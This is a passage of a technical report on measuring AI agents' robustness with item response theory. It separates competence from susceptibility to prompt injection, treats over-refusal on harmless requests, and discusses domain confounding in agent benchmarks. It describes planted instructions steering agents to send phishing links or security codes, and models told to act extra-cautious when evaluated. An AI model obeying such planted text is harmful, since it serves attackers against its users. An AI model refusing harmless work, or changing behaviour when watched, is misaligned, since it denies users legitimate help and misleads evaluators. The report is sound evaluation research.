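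### Over-refusal, ignorance and confusion

A robustness estimate based only on harmful requests does not separate good judgement from a habit of refusing. Suppose model A refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and 50%. If all the harmful requests are equally difficult, B's estimated robustness is 0.8 logits higher. But A is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because B also refuses half of the harmless ones.

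According to *PowerBench* (2026), XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks of harmless requests, show that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends including harmless items in every robustness test. The choice of items matters, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. Scoring such items is fairly easy. In the same audit, two judge models' measurements of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, compared with 0.356 for compliance with harmful requests.

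Without harmless items, an evaluator might try to detect over-refusal from the pattern of a model's results. Person-fit statistics compare that pattern with the one the IRT model predicts. A language model that resists strong attacks but not weak ones fits poorly, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling language models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some were told to do this on every HarmBench item, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

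At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit detected 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of the runs with uniform caution, which raised estimated robustness by a median of 1.69 logits and mostly produced results like those of a more robust model. Comparing the new estimate with an older one for the same model detected 84% of these runs, but this comparison cannot detect over-refusal that predates the older estimate.

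A model can also appear robust because it lacks knowledge. WMDP-Bio asks about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues counted a correct answer as unsafe, so a model that knows no biology does well. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how much dangerous help a model could give, but it doesn't measure whether the model would withhold knowledge that it has.

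How confusion affects a score depends on the scoring method. A judge that checks for harmful content will pass a garbled reply because it contains none, while a string match for refusals will fail it. Confusion may be rare among current chat models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found confusion in 2.2% of the checked replies from the one model family suspected of it.

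### Does one factor mean one cause?

When one trait fits the results well, a single mechanism may lie behind them. Requests about weapons, fraud and harassment have little in common, so if models that refuse one kind also refuse the others, a shared tendency to refuse is the simplest explanation. Zhang and colleagues argue for this explanation because the first factor is about seven times as large as the second. They also cite research that traced refusal to a single direction in models' internal activity. This internal evidence is stronger than the comparison of factor sizes because it does not depend on which models are in the sample.

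A large general factor is, by itself, poor evidence for a single cause. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, a study of number skills, quotes van Bork and colleagues' warning that positively correlated tests will always support a general factor, "whether or not a general factor underlies the data". *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares three explanations of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. There may be one general ability, the tests may draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, or separate abilities may strengthen each other as a child develops. All three explanations predict positive correlations between tests.

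Two separate mechanisms can look like a single trait when they are correlated. Suppose each mechanism determines half the items on a benchmark, and their levels correlate at *r* across the tested models. Ignoring noise, the first factor explains (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance and is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) times as large as the second. With *r* = 0.8, it explains 90% and is nine times as large. Zhang and colleagues accepted a single trait if this ratio was above 3, but two separate mechanisms would exceed that whenever *r* was above 0.5. HarmBench's traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, which would give a ratio of 8.3.

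Such correlations are likely among language models because developers improve many things at once. A company that trains a larger model may also give it more safety training, so knowledge, comprehension and refusal all rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar effect on capability benchmarks, where a dominant factor seemed to reflect mainly model size and disappeared from a statistical model that accounted for size separately. Fitting a one-trait model also does not reveal the other traits. *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing* found that fitting one trait to items that measure several tends to "filter out" the difference.

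Whether one cause or two produced the factor matters for predicting what happens when only one of them changes, though it may not matter for ranking existing models. If robustness scores rose partly because models became better at recognising disguised requests, extra refusal training may not have the expected effect on a small model. Researchers can find out how many causes there are by testing models in which the suspected causes don't vary together, such as large models with little safety training or the same model before and after a single change.

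### From chat replies to agents

These studies score answers to single prompts, which removes most of the competence problem described in earlier sections. The attack is in the prompt, so the model is always exposed to it. Completing the attacker's goal usually means writing one reply, which a fluent model can do unless it lacks the necessary knowledge. Robustness on a chat benchmark therefore mostly reflects the middle step, whether the model goes along with the request.

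Complying with a harmful request is different from obeying a prompt injection. On HarmBench, the user asks for something harmful, and the model can refuse because of the request's content. A planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as a calendar entry, and it is hostile because an attacker wrote it. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves note that a model may be robust to direct harmful requests yet vulnerable to prompt injection. The command-line agents in the INFUSE tests almost never refused explicitly, so refusal strictness, the main trait HarmBench measures, can explain very little of their apparent resistance.

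Agents also differ in exposure and completion, so a single trait can rank them in the wrong order. In the earlier example, the weak agent had a lower ASR than the strong one (12.0% against 17.1%). If all the attacks are equally strong, the weak agent is 0.4 logits more robust under a Rasch model. But on the adoption step alone, the strong agent is 1.8 logits more resistant.

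## Models with separate traits for competence and susceptibility

If one trait mixes competence with resistance, a researcher can give each agent two traits instead. The researcher can then add the traits in one formula, treat susceptibility as a change from the agent's clean results, or write a separate formula for each step of an attack. Only the additive version comes from the literature on AI evaluation, where a textbook demonstrates it on simulated data. The other two adapt psychologists' models to this problem. Nobody appears to have fitted any of the three to results from attacked agents.

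### Adding the traits together

Stanford AIMS Lab extends its one-trait robustness formula to two traits:

P(passes) = σ(*a*₁θ + *a*₂*r* − *b*).

Here θ is a language model's ordinary ability (competence) and *r* is its robustness to attack (resistance). The loadings *a*₁ and *a*₂ set how much each trait matters on a given item. An ordinary exam question has a large *a*₁ and an *a*₂ close to zero, so only ability counts. An adversarial item has a large *a*₂ and a small or moderate *a*₁.

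The textbook's simulation generates standard and adversarial items for language models whose two traits are only weakly correlated, then fits the formula to the results. Scores on the two kinds of item are also weakly correlated, and the loadings fall into two clear groups. This shows that the method can find two traits in data generated from two traits, but it is not evidence about how the traits of real agents are related.

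With real data, the formula does not by itself determine which traits it measures. A researcher could replace competence and resistance with their sum, *S* = θ + *r*, and their difference, *D* = θ − *r*. Since

*a*₁θ + *a*₂*r* = ½(*a*₁ + *a*₂)*S* + ½(*a*₁ − *a*₂)*D*,

the new traits reproduce every prediction exactly. Chen and colleagues, in their IRT review, call this rotational indeterminacy. The usual cure is to set some loadings to zero because of how the items were designed. Stewart and colleagues did this for HarmBench by letting each type of request load on one trait only.

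For agents, clean runs are the natural place to start. They contain no attack, so their loading on resistance must be zero, which fixes the meaning of competence, θ, but not of resistance, *r*. If every attacked item also draws on competence, a researcher can add any multiple of θ to *r* and adjust the attacked items' competence loadings, *a*₁, to compensate. This changes the correlation between the two traits without changing the fit. The textbook describes this correlation as an empirical quantity, but that is true only if some attacked items need no competence. A run that puts the hostile text directly in front of the agent and asks for something trivial would come close to meeting this condition.

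Adding the traits is also doubtful in itself, because it lets one trait make up for the other. Suppose an agent passes an attacked run only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, and suppose both loadings are 1 and *b* = 2. The additive model then gives the same 88% pass rate to an agent with θ = 2 and *r* = 2 and an agent with θ = 7 and *r* = −3. But if σ(*r*) is the chance of ignoring the attack, the second agent ignores it only 5% of the time. When it obeys the attack, it is too capable to fail at the attacker's goal by accident, so it should pass only about 5% of its runs.

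The additive formula also fails when the score measures the attacker's success. Competence helps an agent carry out the attacker's goal, but an agent that adopts that goal in 1% of attacks cannot have an attack success rate (ASR) above 1%. The formula predicts a higher ASR if the agent is competent enough.

Adding ability and robustness is easier to defend for some other adversarial items, such as exam questions with misleading wording. A language model with strong subject knowledge may answer correctly despite the wording, so ability can compensate for poor robustness.

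In a noncompensatory model, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Embretson and Yang develop one in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* that goes back to work from 1980. A person must succeed at every component of an item, and the probability of solving the item is the product of the component probabilities. Zhou and colleagues give an example from AI evaluation. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Comparing sums would wrongly predict success, because the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

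*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter version to benchmarks. Each item requires a set of attributes. A language model that has all of them passes unless it slips, and one that lacks any of them passes only by guessing. This version treats each attribute as either present or absent, which is too coarse for susceptibility.

### Susceptibility as a change from clean results

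A second approach is to measure what an attack does to the user's task. In a clean run, the agent's chance of completing the task depends on its competence θ and the task difficulty *b*, as in the Rasch model. An attack then lowers that chance by an amount that depends on the agent's susceptibility *s* and the attack strength *k*:

P(completes task, clean) = σ(θ − *b*)

P(completes task, attacked) = σ(θ − *b* − (*s* + *k*)).

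For example, an agent with θ = 2 completes a task with *b* = 0 in 88% of clean runs. If *s* + *k* = 1.5, it completes the same task in 62% of attacked runs.

Clean runs determine θ and *b*, up to the usual choice of zero point. The difference between clean and attacked runs then determines the total shift, *s* + *k*, for each pair of agent and attack. Splitting the shift takes several agents that face the same attacks:

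| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift for agent A | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift for agent B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

B's shift is 0.5 larger than A's on both attacks, so B is 0.5 logits more susceptible. Attack 2 is 1 logit stronger than attack 1. As on any IRT scale, only these differences have meaning. The table can also show when the model doesn't fit. If B's shift on attack 2 were 3.0, no values of *s* and *k* would fit all four cells, which would mean that some attacks affect one agent more than the model allows, relative to the other agent.

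Psychologists have used a model of this kind for decades to study people who take a test more than once. Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, gives each person an initial ability and one or more "modifiabilities", which represent how much that person changes. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013), in *Measuring change for a multidimensional test*, write out which traits count on each occasion:

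| | Initial ability | Change by second test | Change by third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third test | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For agents, the clean run replaces the first test and the attacked run replaces the second. Susceptibility is modifiability with the sign reversed, since a more susceptible agent loses more ability. Attack strength corresponds to the average change between the two runs. Changes accumulate in Embretson's model because people build on what they have learned, but a researcher can reset an agent after every run, so each attack would add its own change to the initial ability alone.

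Cho and colleagues show why a single baseline may not be enough. They analysed results from 109 pupils who took the same mathematics test twice before a teaching programme and once after it. For pupils without a diagnosed learning disability, average ability rose by 0.69 logits between the first two tests and by a further 2.55 by the last, so only part of the total gain can be due to the programme. With agents, a second set of clean runs would show how much results vary without an attack.

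The model also assumes that a task is equally difficult in both conditions apart from the attack's effect on the agent. Cho and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption with checks for differential item functioning and found no serious violation. Some AgentDojo cases violate it. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents. Even a fully resistant agent could not complete that task, but the model would count the failure as an effect of attack strength or susceptibility.

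*DIBench* (2026) tests phone-operating agents that choose between candidates such as products. It pairs each attacked case with a clean one that uses the same random seed, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent picks the attacker's candidate in the attacked run but not in the clean one. An agent that would have chosen that candidate anyway is therefore not counted as susceptible.

Pairs are uninformative when the agent fails the clean task. *AgentLSD* (2026) set traps for agents working on hacking challenges and first ran each combination of agent and challenge five times without traps. The agents succeeded in 136 of 330 clean trials with the default instructions. Some combinations never succeeded, and *AgentLSD* concludes that these cannot be used to measure damage from traps. The formula also implies this, since if an agent completes a task in 1% of clean runs, a downward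 shift of one logit reduces its success rate to 0.4%, a change that would take thousands of runs to detect.

In this model, *s* measures how much an attack disrupts the user's task, not how readily the agent obeys the attacker. An agent that recognises every attack and stops work has a large shift and would look highly susceptible, while an agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's has no shift. The estimate also depends on how often the agent reads the attack. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when there is no attack and 40% when it reads one. If it reads the attack in every run, the shift is 1.79 logits. If it reads the attack in a random half of its runs, its success rate is 60% and the shift is only 0.98 logits, although the agent is equally vulnerable in both cases.

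### When equal drops are not equal

The baseline-and-change model measures damage in log-odds, and this choice can determine which agent looks more susceptible. Suppose attacks reduce one agent's success rate on the user's tasks from 90% to 60% and another's from 50% to 20%. Both lose 30 percentage points, but the first agent looks more susceptible in log-odds because it drops by 1.79, compared with 1.39 for the second.

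| | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Log-odds lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 | 33% |
| Weaker agent | 50% | 20% | 30 | 1.39 | 60% |

Both agents lose 30 percentage points. The stronger agent loses more in log-odds, because its odds of success fall by a factor of 6, from 9 to 1.5, while the weaker agent's fall by a factor of 4, from 1 to 0.25. But the weaker agent loses a much larger share of the tasks it could do before.

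Published work uses all three measures. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares defended and undefended language models in percentage points, and *AgentLSD* reports percentage changes from the clean result. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested how the wording of a user's request affects attacks on coding agents, reports odds ratios. Terse, indirect requests multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 0.71. At that ratio, an attack success rate of 50% would fall to 42%, and a rate of 10% would fall to 7%.

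The right measure depends on what an attack does. If it makes a fixed fraction of runs fail on any task, the share of successes lost should stay constant. If it acts like extra task difficulty, perhaps by filling the context with distracting material, the loss in log-odds should stay constant. A constant loss in points is harder to justify, but could occur if the attack causes failure on one group of tasks that every agent can otherwise complete.

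Researchers can test this by giving one agent tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the stronger agent in the table also tries harder tasks and completes them in 50% of clean runs. Under the same attack, its success rate on these tasks should be 33% if the loss is a constant share of the clean rate, 20% if it is constant in percentage points, and 14% if it is constant in log-odds. A moderately large experiment can distinguish these predictions.

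Using the wrong scale can create a difference in susceptibility where none exists. Suppose that planted text overwrites essential information in half the tasks. An agent that completed 90% of tasks without the planted text now completes 45%, and one that completed 30% now completes 15%. Both lose half their successes, for a reason unrelated to whether they obey planted instructions. But the first agent's log-odds of success fall by 2.40 and the second's by 0.89, so under the baseline-and-change model, the more competent agent would appear 1.5 logits more susceptible.

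### One formula for each step

Measuring obedience itself requires a model of what happens between the attack and its outcome. *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) describes a family of models that represent such a process as a series of yes-or-no questions. One example is a questionnaire that asks whether a person has ever been in a certain situation and, if so, whether they felt a certain emotion. How often people get into the situation is one trait, and how they react to it is another. Exposure corresponds to getting into the situation, and adoption corresponds to the reaction.

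Applied to an attacked run, the approach gives three equations:

P(exposed) = σ(θ − *e*)

P(adopts, given exposure) = σ(*s* + *k*)

P(completes, given adoption) = σ(θ − *g*).

Here *e* is the competence the agent needs to reach the planted text, and *g* is the competence it needs to carry out the attacker's goal. Susceptibility *s* and attack strength *k* now affect only adoption, so *s* matches this report's definition of susceptibility. The predicted ASR is the product of the three probabilities. High competence therefore cannot make up for a low probability of adoption, so an agent that adopts 1% of attacks has an ASR of at most 1%.

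Each run supplies an answer to as many of the three questions as it reached:

| What happened in the run | Exposed | Adopted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never reached the text | 0 | – | – |
| It read the text and ignored it | 1 | 0 | – |
| It adopted the attacker's goal but failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It reached the attacker's goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A dash means the run provides no evidence on that question. De Boeck and Partchev recommend the same treatment for blank answers in exams. Examiners often mark blanks as wrong or ignore them, but both choices rest on untested assumptions. Treating a blank as a separate outcome lets researchers estimate how ability relates to the tendency to skip questions.

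The observations that determine each quantity are then:

| Quantity | Observation |
|---|---|
| Competence θ and task difficulty *b* | Success in clean runs |
| Difficulty of reaching the text, *e* | Whether the text entered the context |
| Susceptibility *s* and attack strength *k* | Whether exposed agents adopted the attacker's goal |
| Difficulty of the attacker's goal, *g* | Whether agents that adopted the goal reached it |

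This model can correct the selection problem that affects a conditioned ASR. In the earlier example of two equally susceptible agents, the weak one looked more resistant because it had usable results only for the easy tasks. The strong agent fell for 10% of attacks on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, which in the step model means that the attacks on hard tasks are 1.79 logits stronger. Because the two agents behave identically on the easy tasks, the model gives them the same susceptibility and predicts that the weak agent would also fall for 40% of the hard-task attacks it never reached. This assumes that the difference in attack strength is the same for both agents.

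Using one θ for clean tasks, exposure and completion also assumes that the same trait governs all three. An agent might be good at finding documents and bad at filling in forms. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that most models of this family have a separate personal trait for each question. Researchers can fit both versions and compare them, as De Boeck and Partchev did with a questionnaire on verbal aggression, which 316 people answered with "no", "perhaps" or "yes". In the two-trait version, one trait governed whether people moved from "no" to at least "perhaps", and the other governed whether they went on to "yes". This version fitted clearly better, and the traits correlated at only 0.39. A scale that looks simple may therefore involve different traits at different points.

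The step model would also better explain the results in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, where moving the planted text from the first tool result to the second lowered the ASR mainly because fewer runs reached it. In a one-trait model, the second position would appear to be a much weaker attack, while in the step model most of the change would be in *e*, not *k*.

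### Why success counts are not enough

The step model needs traces (records of what happened during each run) because very different parameter values can produce the same score. An ASR of 12% could come from an agent that is exposed in 50% of runs, adopts 60% of the attacks it reads and completes 40% of the goals it adopts. It could also come from an agent that is always exposed, adopts 12% of attacks and always completes the goal.

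Clean runs and more agents may not resolve the ambiguity. The next table has three agents whose competence is known from clean runs. For simplicity, the agents complete every goal they adopt.

| Agent | Clean success | ASR | Explanation 1: exposed × adopts | Explanation 2: exposed × adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 50% × 40% | 100% × 20% |
| Middling | 73% | 29% | 73% × 40% | 100% × 29% |
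| Strong | 88% | 35% | 88% × 40% | 100% × 35% |

In the first explanation, the agents are equally susceptible, but the stronger ones read more of the attacks. In the second, all the agents read every attack, but the stronger ones are more susceptible. Both explanations fit the clean results and the attack success rates exactly. Counting how often the attack text entered each agent's context would show which is correct.

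A larger and more varied set of attacks could favour one explanation, because the equations restrict how exposure changes with competence. But the conclusion would depend on the exact shape of the logistic curve, which nobody has verified for agents. Some ambiguity would remain however much data there was, because *e* and *g* enter the product in the same way and swapping them leaves every agent's ASR unchanged. A well-hidden text with an easy goal therefore looks the same as an obvious text with a hard one. De Boeck and Partchev's method rules out such cases by requiring every path through the questions to end in a different recorded outcome. A benchmark that records only whether the attack succeeded does not meet this requirement, because three of the four paths end in "failed".

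Full traces are the best solution. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted a unique token in 950 runs of systems built on five language models and tracked it through four stages: exposed, persisted, relayed to another agent and executed. Exposure was 100% for all five models, so any difference in their results arose after that stage. For these runs, *e* is irrelevant, and the adoption step would not need correcting for missed attacks.

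Adoption is harder to observe than exposure because someone has to interpret the agent's behaviour. In *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that automatically searches for attacks on web agents, a judge agent labels each run a success if the web agent adopted and completed the attacker's goal, partial if it only adopted the goal, and a failure otherwise. The failure label covers both attacks the agent never saw and attacks it resisted, but the judge also diagnoses failures and separates the two by noting when the instruction was in the context and the agent ignored it.

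Another option is to guarantee that one step of the attack succeeds. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studied attacks on the OpenClaw agent that first alter one of its permanent files and later exploit the change. When the first phase of an attack did not always work, the researchers put the altered content in place before the session began. That phase then succeeded in 100% of runs by construction, so they could measure the second by itself.

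Researchers can also measure completion separately. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can run the attacker's goals as ordinary user tasks. The success rate in these runs estimates *g* without any hostile instruction. With this estimate and a record of exposure, a researcher can calculate the adoption rate from the ASR without a judge. If agents are exposed in 80% of runs, complete the goal 50% of the time when a user requests it and have an ASR of 10%, the adoption rate is 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 25%. This assumes that an agent carries out an injected goal as well as a requested one. If agents sometimes start to obey an injection and then stop, the calculated rate would be too low.

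### The nearest fits to real results

Published studies have fitted parts of these models to real results, but none of them combines separate estimates of an agent's competence and susceptibility.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents against users who tried to obtain undeserved benefits. It fitted a logistic regression with a term for each language model, adjusting for business domain and differences between evaluators. It then used the regression to predict how often attacks would succeed if each language model had faced every case. This makes the comparison fairer when test conditions differ, but it still produces only one vulnerability estimate per language model, so a model that fails to carry out the attacker's request gets the same credit as one that refuses.

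*Beyond the Payload* recorded results for both the attacker and the user in 1,917 runs. It fitted separate regressions for outcomes such as attack success and functional success, with no shared competence trait linking them. The regressions estimate the effects of prompts, task types and software settings rather than the traits of agents.

The model closest to the baseline-and-change model comes from research on nudges, design features that steer a choice without forbidding the alternatives. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) analysed which products agents selected in six categories. Its regression has a separate baseline for each agent and an effect for the experimental condition, which can vary with whether the agent uses reasoning. It lacks a separate condition effect for each agent, which would represent that agent's susceptibility. Adding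 one would take a small change to the formula, but the baseline would still represent a preference for the target product rather than competence at a task.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, estimated individual deviations, though for a task with no attacks. They had 17 language models grade pupils' answers and fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for how much better or worse each grader did on a particular question than its overall ability would predict. To check the method, they simulated new results from the fitted model and estimated everything again. The new estimates correlated with the values used in the simulation at above 0.99 for ability and about 0.90 for difficulty. They did not report the same check for the deviations, which are the counterpart of susceptibility. The fitting procedure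 also pulled the deviations towards zero five times as strongly as the other estimates.

The closest published analysis to the step model is in *Hidden in Memory*, which calculates the success rate of an attack on an agent's memory by multiplying the rates at which the agent stores the false memory, later retrieves it once stored, and acts on it once retrieved. But these rates are averages for a particular set of cases, and the analysis does not derive traits of agents and properties of attacks from them.

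The published counts from MobileWorldSafety, the Android benchmark described earlier, allow a rough first attempt. The table converts two agents' success at each step into log-odds.

| Step | Gemini-3-Pro | MAI-UI-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2.38 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| Adoption, if exposed | 0.70 | −0.39 | 1.09 |
| Completion, if adopted | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0.51 |

Judged by ASR alone, Gemini-3-Pro appears 1.50 logits less robust than MAI-UI-8B. At the adoption step, the gap is 1.09 logits, so Gemini-3-Pro still looks more susceptible, but by less. If the same competence governed exposure and completion, we would expect similar gaps at those two steps. The gap is 1.86 logits at exposure and 0.51 at completion, so finding the text and carrying out the goal may require different skills, although the two agents had only 18 completion failures between them.

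This calculation treats all 142 tasks as equally difficult and all the attacks as equally strong, so it is not a fit of the step model and does not correct for the many tasks in which MAI-UI-8B never reached the planted text. That correction would require each agent's result on each task, which the published totals do not include.

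## Confounding across domains

Moving an agent from one domain to another, such as from banking to workplace chat, changes how hard the user's tasks are, how often the agent comes across planted text and how readily it obeys that text. Causes that change together like this are confounded, meaning the results alone cannot show how much each contributed. Confounding can also distort comparisons between agents. One agent may have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than another only because more of its results come from a domain where attacks succeed more often.

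### What changes between domains

In 2024, the ASR against GPT-4o was 92% in AgentDojo's Slack domain, compared with 47.7% across the whole benchmark. Typical cases from Slack and Workspace differ in several ways at once:

| | Slack | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | Invite a new colleague, whose address is on her website | Count and summarise the day's appointments |
| Where the attacker writes | Web pages | Emails and calendar entries |
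| Attacker's goal | Send a phishing link to a colleague | Send a security code to an outside address |

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the Slack rate is so high because the attacker controls much of the text that the tools return. But the attackers' goals may also matter, since the researchers found that attacks rarely succeed when the goal is unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

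A 2026 replication found an even sharper contrast with a much weaker agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the first eight user tasks in three domains, paired with every attacker goal in the same domain. These are the averages over three runs without a defence:

| Domain | Attacked cases | ASR | User's task done under attack |
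|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 40 | 58% | 48% |
| Banking | 72 | 19% | 32% |
| Workspace | 48 | 0% | 56% |

The agent did best at the user's tasks in Workspace, so incompetence at those tasks cannot explain the 0% attack success rate there. The agent read the planted text and ignored it, though half of the attackers' goals were also too hard for it. The paper attributes the contrast with banking and Slack to the type of task. Workspace tasks mostly involve reading and summarising, whereas in banking and Slack the agent is already sending money or posting messages, so an attacker's extra action fits in more easily. Workspace had only 48 cases, so the true rate there could still be as high as about 7%.

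An overall ASR therefore depends on how many cases each domain contributes. Workspace has 240 of the 629 cases in the original AgentDojo (38%), but 560 of 949 (59%) in the version that Chang and colleagues analysed. If the small agent behaved identically in both versions, with the rates in the table, its ASR over these three domains would be 18% with the original case counts and 11% with the newer ones. Such a change in mixture may partly explain why GPT-4o had a lower ASR on the UK version of AgentDojo than on the original. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that removing items from over-represented subject areas substantially changed overall scores on benchmarks where models' performance was uneven.

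Domains also differ in other kinds of test. In the customer-service tests of *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, attacks succeeded in about 56% of airline cases, 28 to 54 percentage points more than in the other lines of business. However, a domain's name does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. *Divide and Inject* (2026), which tested attacks split into fragments, found an average ASR of 69.8% in email, 59.3% in GitHub and 55.0% in Slack, which had been the most dangerous of the three in the replication.

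### How a safer agent can look worse

Suppose researchers test agent X mostly in Slack and agent Y mostly in Workspace:

| | Slack | Workspace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 40/80 (50%) | 1/20 (5%) | 41/100 (41%) |
| Agent Y | 12/20 (60%) | 8/80 (10%) | 20/100 (20%) |

X is safer in both domains, yet its overall ASR is twice as high. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. The overall figures mostly reflect the difference between Slack and Workspace. If Y had faced X's mix of trials, its ASR would have been 50%, compared with 41% for X.

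Giving both agents the same trials may not remove the confounding. Suppose each agent now faces 100 trials in Slack and 100 in Workspace. X navigates Slack well but often fails to navigate Workspace, so it reads the planted text in 80 Slack trials and 20 Workspace trials. Y has the opposite strengths and reads it in 20 Slack trials and 80 Workspace trials. If the agents respond to the text as before, the attacker again succeeds 41 times against X and 20 times against Y.

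| | Agent X | Agent Y | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over all 200 trials | 20.5% | 10% | Y |
| ASR given exposure | 41% | 20% | Y |
| ASR in Slack, all 100 trials | 40% | 12% | Y |
| ASR in Slack, given exposure | 50% | 60% | X |
| ASR in Workspace, given exposure | 5% | 10% | X |

To correct the ranking, the researcher has to both condition on exposure and report Slack separately. The researcher can then average the domain rates, using the same weights for each agent. Equal weights give 27.5% for X and 35% for Y. An organisation that plans to use the agent mainly in Slack should give Slack more weight.

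When there are many agents and some results are missing, an IRT model can make a similar correction. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated eight security products that had to detect attacks of different difficulty. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mainly hard ones. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while a 2PL IRT model recovered the true ranking exactly.

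Kang then varied the number of missing results and the range of difficulty. The correlation for simple averages fell as low as 0.24 when systems tended to lack results for either the easy items or the hard ones, but it never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The correlation for the 2PL model stayed above 0.99, but this comparison favours it because Kang generated the data from a 2PL model. The simulations also guaranteed the overlap that IRT needs, since every system faced at least two items and every item had results from at least three systems.

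### Differential item functioning and anchor items

Fair averages can rank agents, but they do not reveal whether a particular attack is unusually strong in one domain. This is a question about differential item functioning (DIF), which the HarmBench audit looked for between developers and which can also occur between domains. The absence of DIF is called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives Meredith's formal definition:

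F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the result, ξ is the trait, g is the group or setting, and F is the probability distribution of the result. At a given level of the trait, this distribution should be the same in every group or setting.

In practice, one setting is often harder overall, and researchers want to know which items differ by more than that. They can find out with anchor items, which they assume behave alike in every setting apart from the overall difference. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method on translated test questions. They fitted a Rasch model separately in each language, then used the anchors to put the difficulty estimates on a common scale. An invented example shows the calculation:

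| Item | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Both anchors are 0.5 logits higher in Swahili, so the researcher subtracts 0.5 from every difference. This shift may occur because Swahili is harder for these models, or only because the two fits have different zero points. Either way, question 3 is another 1.2 logits harder in Swahili, perhaps because of a poor translation.

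Even careful translations of the same question can differ a good deal in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues tested 102 language models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. The rank correlation between the problems' difficulties in two languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination was much less consistent across languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10. The researchers used as anchors the quarter of problems whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

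This way of choosing anchors is partly circular. A researcher needs a common scale to find items that behave alike in two settings, but the anchors provide that scale. If every question became 0.5 logits harder in Swahili because of bad translation, the results would look the same as if the models were worse at Swahili.

### A model for ten languages

The fullest published model of this kind for AI safety comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied how well language models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Their dataset has 315 requests, each in all ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, made from 16 models with up to four settings for the randomness of the replies, and collected ten replies from each configuration to each prompt. This produced 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded as safe or unsafe. The probability of a safe reply is

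P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Symbol | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | The model's robustness in English |
| δ | Model and language | How much more or less robust the model is in this language |
| β | Request | How hard the request is to resist in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder this language makes every request |
| τ | Request and language | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ predict |
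| α | Request | Discrimination |

The term τ is the DIF. A model with θ = 2 replies safely 88% of the time to an English request with β = 0 and α = 1. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8 in Swahili, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the model replies safely 60% of the time.

#### Restrictions on the estimates

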